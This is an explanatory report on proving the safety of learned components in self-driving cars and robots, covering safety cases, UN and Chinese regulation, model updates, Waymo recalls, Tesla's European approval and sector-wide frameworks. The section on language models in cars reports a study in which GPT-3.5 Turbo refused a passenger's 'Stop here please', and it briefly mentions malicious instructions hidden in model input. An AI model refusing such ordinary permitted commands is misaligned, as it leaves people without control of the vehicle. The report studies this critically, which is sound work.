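Suppose a detector finds all of 100 varied stop signs. A detector that misses 1 sign in 100 would do this 37% of the time, and one that misses 1 in 20 would do it 0.6% of the time, so a perfect score is about 60 times as likely with the better detector. If all 100 photographs show the same sign on a sunny day, both detectors would almost certainly find it every time. The ratio is then close to 1, so the test provides almost no evidence about which detector was tested, although the reported score is the same.

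*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's approach. The top claim of the safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. Below it, Waymo groups hazards by whether they arise from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour, or the running of the service, such as those involving passengers or emergency crews. A separate review examines the credibility of the arguments and evidence, and the case includes objections as defeaters. Waymo treats the result as provisional and can reopen it in response to data from the road.

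This structure is sensible, but Waymo has published the method and not the complete case. Outsiders can judge the kinds of question Waymo asks, but not whether it answered a particular defeater well.

### From a defeater to a decision

The signs missing from the map may be temporary ones at roadworks, which are harder to detect. This defeater undermines the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim, not the evidence itself.

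The engineers test the detector on 600 temporary signs, and it misses 60. At that rate, the car could miss ten times as many signs as the claim allows, so the defeater stands.

They could ban the car from roadworks, but it would then need a reliable way to recognise them. They decide instead to make the car approach every junction ready to stop when it detects cones or barriers. In tests, this works at 95% of the junctions where the detector misses the sign. The chance of missing a sign is now

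1/100 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

The claim holds again, with a twofold margin. But a second reviewer points out that some roadworks have no cones. The team can't find out how common these are, so it records the objection as a residual doubt and releases the software on condition that somebody counts the missed signs.

A fleet that drives a million miles a week meets 200,000 stop signs. If the calculation is right, the fleet misses about 10 of them a week, and the limit in the claim is 20. The count would then exceed 20 by chance only about once in 600 weeks, so a higher count is a good reason to reopen the safety case. The team needs an independent way to count misses, such as checking recordings against a later version of the map, because a car has no record of a sign it missed.

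Given this count, the target of one missed sign in 10,000 may also be too lax, even though it sounds strict. Few cities would tolerate a fleet that runs 20 stop signs a week.

### The UN's rules for automated driving

Safety cases will soon have legal force in many countries. On 24 June 2026 the UN Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) vehicle forum adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

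Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UNECE publishes the text as document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137.

Manufacturers must run a safety management system, a set of company procedures that covers the driving system from development to use on the road. UN News (2026) reports that the management system must be audited. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft global regulation, calls the safety case the regulation's "center of gravity". In the safety case, the manufacturer must argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable and support this with the virtual, track and road tests mentioned earlier. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or more tests.

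After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. The vehicle also needs a protected data recorder, so that investigators can work out what the driving system did.

The draft that Sidley describes sets no numerical limits on performance, but it requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Nobody could prove this for every street, so the authority has to judge the manufacturer's argument. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on management, safety cases and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations.

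Authorities will need help to judge such arguments consistently. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) treats the required level of safety, that of a "competent and careful" human driver, as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. The forum is due to consider the guidance for adoption in March 2027, about two months after the regulation could take effect (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). Britain has also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and vice versa.

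The United States doesn't have to adopt the global regulation. Countries that signed the agreement behind it are expected to start a national process, but a country that decides against the regulation need only explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the regulation into law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management.

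### China's mandatory standard

In August 2026 China announced its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles but not to automated parking. It requires simulation, field and road tests, as well as safety assurance throughout the product's life, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

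The required level of safety is that of a qualified and attentive human driver. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) adds that a Level 3 car must check that its driver can take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to do so, the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself.

| | UN rules | China's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Passenger and goods vehicles, and some light vehicles | Passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, without automated parking |
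| Required safety | That of a competent and careful driver | That of a qualified and attentive driver |
| Tests | Virtual, track and road | Simulation, field and road |
| In force | End of January 2027, unless too many governments object | 1 July 2027 |

China's representative told a UN working party in January that China's national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

### What the rules ask of learned components

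The UN draft and the Chinese standard apply to learned components mainly through requirements on the whole vehicle. Neither Sidley nor NHTSA lists a requirement specific to machine learning in the UN draft, and the China Daily reports mention none in the Chinese standard. The safety case has to cover a stop-sign detector, for example, because the detector can cause a collision, but the manufacturer decides how much to write about the detector's training data.

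Like UL 4600's focus on topics, this avoids tying manufacturers to one technology. But it is riskier in a regulation, because UL 4600 at least gives assessors prompts on machine learning. When Britain and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI in 2025, they argued that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop such features (GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025)). Sweden's representative made a similar point a year later.

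The group's draft reference document identifies risks at five stages: specification, model design and training, data management, verification, and monitoring in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the April version, which notes that current rules may need review to deal with testing and updating AI. The group has asked to deliver the document by June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026)), so the first approvals under Regulation 185 could come before authorities have agreed what to ask about neural networks. Until then, manufacturers can use ISO/PAS 8800 for this part of the safety case, but the accounts of the UN rules mention no requirement to do so.

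### When the model changes

A safety case applies to a particular version of the system. After correcting one line of conventional code, programmers can trace which functions depend on it. But retraining a detector with pictures of posters can change millions of weights at once, so its output for any image may change.

A better average doesn't rule out new failures. Suppose engineers test the old and new versions of a detector on the same 10,000 signs.

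| | New version finds the sign | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version found it | 9,870 | 30 |
| Old version missed it | 50 | 50 |

The new version misses 80 signs and the old one missed 100, but the old version found 30 of those 80. If most of those 30 stand in front of billboards, the car has become more dangerous on streets with billboards, and the earlier tests there no longer support the claim.

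Engineers can look for such changes by running both versions on recorded drives and checking every case where the car would behave differently. The old evidence still applies where the behaviour is the same, but the changed cases need new evidence, and the amount can be large. Suppose the car is allowed at most one collision per 3.85 million km, and the team lets the update add at most a tenth of that rate, or one collision per 38.5 million km. If the new version behaves differently once every 1,000 km, at most 1 in 38,500 of these cases can end in a collision. By the formula for clean tests, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 115,000 changed cases without a collision.

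At one changed case per 1,000 km, the team would need 115 million km of driving to find the changed cases, ten times the distance needed to test a new car from scratch against the original limit. Comparing versions saves time only if engineers can create these cases in a simulator or show by analysis that most of them are harmless. The comparison also can't reveal changed behaviour in situations missing from the recordings.

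The UN forum's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024) recommends that AI updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. It is hard to judge whether a modification is significant from the size of the change to the model, because changing one weight might make the car fail to detect a pedestrian, while a complete retraining might leave its driving almost unchanged. The UN group that maintains Regulation 185 has put system updates and their thresholds on its agenda for the next phase.

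In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a manufacturer manages data, develops and tests models, and controls changes, so that they would not have to approve each model update again. Fixes would reach cars sooner, which matters because a dangerous version stays in use while its fix awaits approval. But an audited process can still produce a bad model. The proposal is more convincing for updates that barely change how the car drives than for those that change how it responds to pedestrians, so it still needs a threshold for deciding which updates require separate approval.

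Cars that learn individually would make the problem much worse. If each of 1,000 cars retrained itself, there would soon be 1,000 different systems, each with about a thousandth of the fleet's mileage as evidence. According to a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated vehicle safety systems don't learn in the field, and retraining creates a new version that must be validated and assessed again before a controlled update.

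Software companies often use DevOps, in which the same teams develop a product, release it, monitor it in use and quickly release improvements. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on applying DevOps to automated driving. This approach can help developers respond quickly to incidents and to steady progress in AI, but safety work takes time. The review collects many proposed solutions and concludes that several problems remain open. Waymo's approach, described in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò and colleagues, 2025), is to assess the remaining risk of every candidate release before approving it.

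### Changes authorised in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a later change follows the authorised plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission.

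For example, the maker of a model that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 92% of tumours overall and 90% on each type of scanner (both figures are invented). A version that found 94% overall but only 85% on one type would fail, so this rule would catch some drops in performance that an average hides.

The manufacturer also has to keep its test data fresh. If it trains 20 inadequate versions and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, on average one will pass.

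This approach would transfer well to planned changes in cars, such as a new camera or a new city with similar streets. It is less useful for surprises, because the FDA wants specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and a manufacturer can't describe a repair for a hazard it hasn't noticed. A car maker could ask for authority to add any newly discovered kind of object to the training data, but the regulator would then be approving a procedure without knowing what it would be used for.

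### Two collisions with the same truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck that faced backwards at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car with no passengers hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second empty Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

Waymo explained in a February 2024 post, *Voluntary recall of our previous software*, that its software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because the pickup stayed at an odd angle to the truck towing it. In ISO 21448's terms, the badly towed pickup was a triggering condition, and the fault was in motion prediction, not in a broken part. A monitor for unfamiliar images might not have helped, since pickups and tow trucks are both common.

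| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | Two collisions, minutes apart |
| 20 December 2023 | Waymo begins to install new software |
| 12 January 2024 | The whole fleet has the update |
| February 2024 | Waymo files a recall covering 444 vehicles |

The hazard analysis, the tests and the monitors in the car all missed the problem, and field monitoring caught it only after the first collision. A repair was on the road nine days later, which is fast for the car industry, but the second car, running the same software, had hit the same truck before anyone could act. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding to the UN rules an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures and a formal route from field findings back to a review of the approval (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

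The Commission also wants manufacturers to track warning signs such as near misses. It presented tests of two simple measures on recordings that included 1,402 crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.88 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.83. But such measures may give no warning of a rare object like the pickup, because a fleet's first encounter with one might be a collision.

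A repair can also fail. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of these incidents happened in November, after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. Waymo filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles in December, and the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026. The district's evidence came from cameras on its own buses, which a manufacturer's monitoring system would not normally include.

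## Single models that perform the whole task

Most of the methods described so far require engineers to divide a machine into parts. For example, engineers give a stop-sign detector its own error limit, test it on labelled images and check it against a map. Some newer cars and robots have no separate detector because a single trained model turns camera images into movements, so engineers need other ways to show that the machine is safe.

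### From a pipeline to one model

A conventional automated car uses a pipeline in which perception software finds objects, prediction software estimates where they will go, planning software chooses a path, and control software turns the path into steering and braking. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, explain that this design gives each part a clear job but loses information between parts. The planner works from a simplified description of the scene that omits much of what the camera recorded.

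An end-to-end model is a single trained model that turns sensor data into actions. Early versions turned a camera image directly into a steering angle. Newer ones often produce a path for the car to follow, and many also produce intermediate results, such as a map of nearby objects. Guan and colleagues still count these as end-to-end because developers train all the stages together for the final task. This training mostly consists of having the model imitate human drivers.

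A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on a huge collection of images and text, then train it further on recordings of driving or robot movements. A robot controlled by such a model can attempt tasks that nobody programmed, so nobody has written safety requirements for them.

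### Steps that no longer apply

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out that ISO 26262 requires evidence for individual software components, including their safety requirements, unit verification and integration tests. A single model that performs the whole task has no such components.

| Step | In a pipeline | In a single model |
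|---|---|---|
| Allocating requirements | The detector must find stop signs in 95% of frames | No part of the model corresponds to the detector |
| Unit tests | Engineers give the detector labelled images and count its errors | Engineers can test only the final path or movement |
| Independent channels | A map or second sensor can contradict the detector | All inputs mix inside one network |
| Updates | Engineers retest the changed part and its connections | Retraining can change any of the machine's behaviour |

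This can make testing much more expensive. In the earlier example, a car missed 1 stop sign in 10,000 because its map and its detector each missed 1 in 100, independently. Engineers could support each of those figures with about 300 signs and no misses. If one model takes in both the map and the images, they have to test the 1 in 10,000 directly, which takes about 30,000 signs. (The pipeline's real advantage is smaller, because independence is itself hard to prove.)

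Hazard analysis still works because it starts from what the whole car does. A missed stop sign gets the same risk rating as before, but engineers can't assign the resulting requirement to anything smaller than the model.

Intermediate results help a little. If the model also draws a map of nearby objects, engineers can check whether the stop sign is on it. But Guan and colleagues warn that a correct intermediate result doesn't guarantee a safe action. The model might mark the sign on the map and still fail to stop.

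Tests of the whole model can mislead too. Open-loop testing, the cheapest kind, compares the model's path with the one a human driver took in a recording. The recording can't respond to the model, so the test doesn't show what happens once the car drifts slightly off the human's path. The car may then meet situations that are rare in the model's training data, and the model's errors can build up. Guan and colleagues also cite research showing that models can do well on these tests by relying more on the car's own motion than on the camera images. Closed-loop simulation, in which the model's choices affect what happens next, provides better evidence but depends on a realistic simulator.

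### The 2017 recommendation

In 2017, soon after researchers had trained a network to steer a car from raw sensor data, Salay and colleagues argued that the unit level "no longer exists" in such a system. Engineers may find regions of a trained network that seem to detect lanes or plan a path, but this structure emerges during training and can change arbitrarily when developers retrain the network on slightly different data. An analysis of one version's parts may therefore be useless for the next.

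They also noted that an end-to-end model sometimes needs exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. They recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end use.

The argument about units still holds, but pipelines have lost some of their advantage. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, explain that fixed interfaces let engineers assure one module at a time and replace it without assuring the whole car again. But as the modules improve, they depend more on each other. The car's best path depends on what other drivers will do, which in turn depends on the car's path. When modules pass information in a circle like this, the car can behave badly even if every value is within its permitted range. Ullrich and colleagues still see a greater problem in designs that use a single AI model, which have no modular validation.

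### Tesla's approval in Europe

Carmakers went ahead with end-to-end driving despite these objections. Tesla has described the city-driving part of its Full Self-Driving software as a single end-to-end neural network since 2024. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a European version called FSD Supervised. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over.

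The system doesn't fully comply with UN Regulation 171, which covers this kind of driver assistance. Tesla's *Article 39* page lists neural-network learning first among the incompatibilities with the regulation. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer shows it is at least as safe as the rules require.

Much of the published evidence concerns the whole car. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that the approval of FSD Supervised followed 18 months of work, 1.6 million km of driving in Europe and checks against more than 400 requirements. Electrek (2026) also reports more than 4,500 test scenarios on tracks and 13,000 rides with customers. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own and a comparison with recent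 Teslas that didn't have the system.

This is a serious test programme, but it can provide only limited evidence about rare harm. By the formula for clean tests, even 1.6 million km without a collision would only show a rate below one in about 530,000 km. Tesla North's *How Dutch Regulators Proved Tesla FSD Was Safe Before European Approval* (2026) reports that nearly 40,000 cars drove about 24 million km with the system in roughly the first two months after approval. A clean record over that distance would show a rate below one in 8 million km, a limit still far above the American road death rate of one in 146 million km. Tesla says its comparisons show associations, not causes.

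The figures also cover the model and an attentive driver together, so they leave out any collision the driver prevents. RDW attributes much of the system's safety to strict monitoring of the driver, who in effect provides the independent channel that the model lacks.

That channel can fail. Popa reports that NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or distracted at the wheel, and that some owners fool the cabin camera with sunglasses or photographs of themselves. RDW stresses that the European and American software versions aren't comparable, so the videos don't show how well the monitoring works in Europe. RDW has also required monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones, which should reveal problems sooner.

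Outsiders can't judge the full safety argument because the assessment has been confidential at Tesla's request since 2024. The first five countries to follow the Netherlands accepted its certificate without running their own tests. Seven countries had approved the system by October. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) reported that a Reuters investigation had found the evidence thinner than Tesla claims. According to the *Q&A* (2026) from ETSC, a European road safety group, EU countries may vote on 15 December on whether to approve the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

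The Dutch approval shows that a regulator can accept a system built on neural networks when a person supervises it. A driverless car would need something to replace that person, so the approval doesn't refute Salay and colleagues.

### Language models in cars

A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model from another company has a further problem, because it usually can't inspect the training data or change how the model learned. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, distinguish upstream assurance, which covers the model's general behaviour, from downstream assurance, which covers its use in a particular vehicle. The carmaker knows which outputs would be dangerous at 100 km/h, but the model's maker, which controls the data and the training, doesn't know the car.

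This undermines the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle, in which engineers trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. Developers of general-purpose models don't collect web-scale training data to meet specific driving safety requirements, such as one about stop signs. Retraining the model for driving may also change unrelated behaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite research in which seemingly harmless extra training had unintended effects.

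ISO/PAS 8800 has a few short sections on value alignment, which it defines as behaviour that fits human values and what people expect the system to do. It suggests five methods: adversarial testing, ethical frameworks, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing. For a language model, value specification can mean written instructions about how to behave. A carmaker can easily add these, but nobody has proved them adequate for safety-critical use. Reward modelling means training on human judgements of the model's answers, which is expensive and mostly up to the model's maker.

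Feakins and colleagues used Talk2Drive, open-source software for controlling a car by voice, to test these concerns. The software transcribes a spoken command and gives the text to a language model, which selects a script to move the vehicle. They tested four models, each with 30 spoken commands for motorways, junctions and parking. The last column shows how far a car travels at 20 metres per second (45 mph) during the longest delay.

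| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 92 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 91 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 105 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Over 17 s | 105 s | 2.1 km |

These delays might be tolerable for choosing a parking space, but not for steering around an obstacle. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models which reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. Their test does not support a conclusion that broad, because delay also depends on hardware and settings, and a carmaker could run a smaller model in the vehicle. But the longest delay matters more than the average, and any replacement would have to keep it within a fixed limit.

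The models also made dangerous choices. When a researcher said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. Developers train models to refuse some requests for safety, but refusing to stop a car can be dangerous. In another case, the transcription of "Slow down and move to the right lane" was empty, and Claude Opus 4.5 moved the car to the left lane.

Thirty commands are enough to show that such failures can happen, but too few to show how often. The three models that never refused a command could still have a true refusal rate of almost 1 in 10. The models agreed with a simple keyword program on 57% to 70% of commands, but this doesn't measure accuracy because the program can be wrong. For example, the program and all four models responded to "Please speed up" by changing lanes.

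Feakins and colleagues then set out a partial safety argument to show what evidence is missing. It covers one hazardous event, delayed steering, with two possible causes, slow responses and misaligned values. For slow responses, the carmaker would have to justify its choice of computing hardware and model, and keep testing the delay. For misaligned values, it would have to choose a suitable model, evaluate it in the car and add safeguards. Both parts of the argument are incomplete because most of the models were too slow, all four disagreed with the keyword program on many commands, and it is unclear how a safety monitor would work. The argument also leaves out other hazards, such as invented facts and malicious instructions hidden in the model's input.

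### What AI companies' frameworks cover

At least 12 companies that make general-purpose models have published a "frontier safety framework", which describes how they will test their most capable models and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that these frameworks focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company might restrict access to it or delay its release.

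NVIDIA supplies computers and models for both cars and robots. The 2026 edition of the same report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the risks in NVIDIA's framework as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale unlawful discrimination. A robot that drops a pan of boiling water falls under none of these. The omission is understandable because companies wrote the frameworks for catastrophes and expect other rules to cover ordinary accidents.

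The frameworks also measure risk differently from the machine standards. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power. A company may say what it will do if a model reaches a "high" level of capability without stating what probability of harm it would accept. A carmaker that needs at most one collision in 3.85 million km can't derive any part of that limit from a capability level.

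*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from established risk management. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Looking for new kinds of risk is what an open world most requires, and no company scored above 10% on it. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse. Anthropic has replaced its framework since the assessment.

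A general-purpose model built into a machine can therefore pass both the model maker's checks and the machine maker's checks without anyone examining how it behaves in that machine. Suppose a company builds a factory robot around such a model, and a worker tells it to clear a bench. The model's maker has tested whether the model can help with cyberattacks, and the robot's maker has certified the emergency stop and the speed limits. But it is possible that neither has measured how often the model throws a bottle of solvent into a bin of hot metal.

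The law still covers part of this gap, because it holds the robot's maker responsible for a safe product. But the maker may have to vouch for behaviour that it cannot trace to training data or fully test.

### The case for single models

Supporters of broadly trained models argue that they may cope better with situations that engineers fail to list. Ullrich and colleagues compare a motorway with a street next to a school where lessons have just ended and children may step out between parked cars. The free space ahead of the car is similar in both, so a planner that receives only the free space can't tell them apart. A model that has learned about schools from millions of pictures and texts might slow down near the school, even if nobody wrote a rule for it. It might also distinguish a real stop sign from one on an insurance company's poster.

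It is plausible that a single model is safer in rare situations, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Ullrich and colleagues report that AI is more accurate than older methods at individual tasks such as perception, which doesn't show that a single model performing the whole task is safer in those situations. They still consider human drivers better at judging scenes like the one outside the school. Guan and colleagues say that existing tests of rare driving situations have incomplete coverage, and warn that a model can explain a scene well and then choose a mediocre path.

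A separate safety layer is a more convincing answer, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Like the rule-checking code described earlier, it blocks any proposed movement that would break a fixed limit. In 2017, Salay and colleagues suggested a similar approach for learned components, in which the component may choose only from a "safety envelope" of known safe behaviours.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model proposes a movement that would cause a collision once every 10,000 km. To keep collisions below one in 3.85 million km, the layer may let through at most 1 in 385 of these proposals. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers must see the layer block about 1,150 dangerous proposals without a miss. If they waited for the model to make these proposals on the road, they would have to drive 11.5 million km, as far as they would to test the whole car. But the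 layer doesn't depend on why a movement is dangerous, so engineers can create the proposals themselves on a test track and analyse the layer's code against a written specification.

The layer still needs sensors that work when the model fails, and it can enforce only limits that somebody can write down. A rule to keep away from solid objects, for example, won't make a car obey a stop sign at an empty junction. Guan and colleagues add that a layer that is too strict can leave the car stuck, while one that is too lax does little. The layer can also hide a poor model, so they want developers to report how often it intervenes.

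Industrial robots already work largely this way. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets reliability levels for safety functions according to the class of robot, as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes. A sensor that detects a person too close to a robot arm can stop the arm whatever model controls it. This matters because a vision-language-action model could misread an instruction or imagine an object, and then move the arm into a worker's space. For that reason, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) treats certified control layers as central to using such models in factories. They don't make the task itself safe, however. The arm could keep its distance from every worker and still put the solvent in the hot metal. (One new test, *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), is specifically about the gap between completing a task and doing so safely.)

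Even stopping safely is difficult for a humanoid robot. An arm bolted to the floor can lock its brakes, but a walking robot that suddenly loses power falls over, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) finds that research on legged robots has focused on keeping them upright or reducing damage from falls, not on certifying a stop on command. It proposes putting an industrial safety controller on the robot. The balancing software then becomes part of the safety layer, and if it is also a trained model, engineers have to assure it as well.

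## Frameworks written for any sector

No EU product law is specific to humanoid robots, so their makers may need guidance that doesn't depend on the product. Several documents besides UL 4600 and AMLAS offer such guidance. Depending on the document, the starting point is a collection of techniques, a set of objectives, the role AI plays in a safety function, or the place where the machine will work.

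### A checklist of techniques

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt at a framework for any sector, written by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Texas. It reviewed 300 papers and sorted machine-learning techniques for open-world use under three engineering strategies: designing the model to be inherently safe, improving its performance and robustness, and detecting its errors while it runs.

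They chose these strategies after comparing learned models against safety standards for ordinary software. They found gaps in specification, transparency, testing, performance and monitoring, which the available techniques close only partly. For example, one technique showed that a network trained to steer a car responded to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. That is reassuring, but nobody has proved that such explanations are complete, and designers mostly use them to improve networks, not to support a safety assessment.

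Mohseni and colleagues suggest using the taxonomy as a "safety checklist" to see whether a design relies too heavily on one strategy. The checklist doesn't start from a hazard or lead to a decision about release, so it isn't a process. The developers of the stop-sign detector could use all three strategies, by breaking its task into smaller ones, training it on more varied images and adding a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, and still not know how many signs the car misses.

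### The Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network for safety engineers, instead lists what developers should be able to show. Its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019) divides a machine into three levels. In a medical diagnosis system, the top level is the whole system. The middle level is how parts such as the scanner, patient records and network fit together. The lowest level is a single computation, such as classifying an image as benign or malignant.

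The first version had objectives only for the lowest level, which it examines from six angles:

| Angle | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Adaptation | Changes after release that skip the full engineering process, including learning during use |
| Experience | The training data and where it came from |
| Task | The performance that the system needs |
| Algorithm | The type of model and its training settings |
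| Software | The code that implements the model |
| Hardware | The processors that run it |

Adaptation includes deciding whether to update a whole fleet at once or deliberately keep some variety, a question few other frameworks address. The two Waymo cars that hit the same badly towed pickup were running the same software. A second version in the fleet might have avoided the second collision, but each version would then have had only part of the fleet's mileage as evidence of its safety.

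Alexander and colleagues described these objectives as theoretical and untried in practice, and as necessary but not sufficient for a safety case. The club has since revised them three times. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), from the club's working group on autonomous systems (SASWG), is meant for any domain and development method. To stay general, it sometimes uses words like "appropriate" and "suitable", and developers must justify how they interpret them. McDermid and colleagues object that such generic guidelines generally lack objective criteria for judging compliance. If an objective requires suitable data, two teams could justify very different datasets, and an assessor would have no common standard for comparing them.

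### The role of AI in a safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469 starts from the safety function, the part of a machine's behaviour that keeps it safe or brings it to a safe state. The report distinguishes three ways AI can be involved. All the examples except the last are from earlier sections.

| Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|
| AI carries out the safety function | A detector that a car relies on to stop at stop signs |
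| A conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls | A program that blocks a battery estimator's output before the battery overheats |
| AI helps engineers develop a safety function | A language model that writes code for an emergency brake |

The stop-sign detector belongs in the first row. Its developers would prefer the second, where ordinary software provides the protection, but that software would need its own way to detect the stop sign. The battery estimator belongs in the second row because ordinary software can detect the danger from voltage and temperature alone.

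The report also classifies AI technology by how far existing safety standards can be applied to it. The detector falls somewhere in the middle, because existing standards cover its hardware and code but not its trained behaviour.

An annex in the 2023 ISO/IEC draft covers the software techniques in IEC 61508 and which of them apply to AI. Other sections cover verification problems, such as the lack of a prior specification and gradual drift. The draft also describes protective measures, including detecting a problem and switching to another component, and supervising the AI and keeping the machine within safe limits. It includes worked examples for a car and a robot.

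TR 5469 sets no requirements, but it may still carry some weight in a dispute. Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts use even such purely informative documents as a guide to what the profession considers good practice.

### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin, a safety specialist, argues that the report's description of an AI system leaves out one of the oldest safety-critical uses of neural networks. The report describes a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses the model and other inputs to produce a result such as a prediction. The algorithm has to be correct but "does not play a functional safety role", so engineers can often handle it with the existing methods of IEC 61508.

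Adaptive flight control is the counterexample. In 1989 the crew of a DC-10 lost the use of all its control surfaces and had to steer with engine thrust. NASA later flew a similar airliner, an MD-11, using thrust alone. The pilots moved the controls as usual, and a neural network translated their inputs into thrust commands. Engineers had trained the network beforehand, but it kept learning in flight.

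A wrong command from such a controller could crash the aircraft, so the controller plays a safety role. It is also a learned component, which IEC 61508 doesn't handle well. Ladkin concludes that the report's architecture doesn't fit adaptive control and that the safety of these systems is still not adequately addressed after the report's publication.

This objection depends partly on what counts as the algorithm. Ladkin applies the word to the whole controller, but many machine-learning engineers would call the trained weights the model and the program that runs them the algorithm. By that definition, the report's description fits the stop-sign detector fairly well, because ordinary coding standards apply to that program.

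But TR 5469 defines neither term, as Ladkin also complains, and the International Electrotechnical Vocabulary has two definitions of "algorithm". The more favourable reading also fails for a network that keeps learning during the flight, because the learning program then changes how the aircraft responds and so affects safety directly.

Ladkin suggests judging a model by three properties. It is precise if the questions it answers have definite answers, accurate if its answers are right, and traceable if it can produce the reasoning behind them. For example, whether a body scan looks "normal" is a vague question, but a model can still answer it accurately, as judged by experts and patient outcomes. These distinctions are useful, but Ladkin does not explain how to turn them into an estimate of risk.

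### From report to requirements

The draft specification TS 22440 adds the requirements that TR 5469 lacks. According to DIN, the first part sets requirements for processes, methods and architectures, and is meant to be used with existing functional safety standards. A car maker would therefore still need ISO 26262. The second part gives guidance, and the third gives examples.

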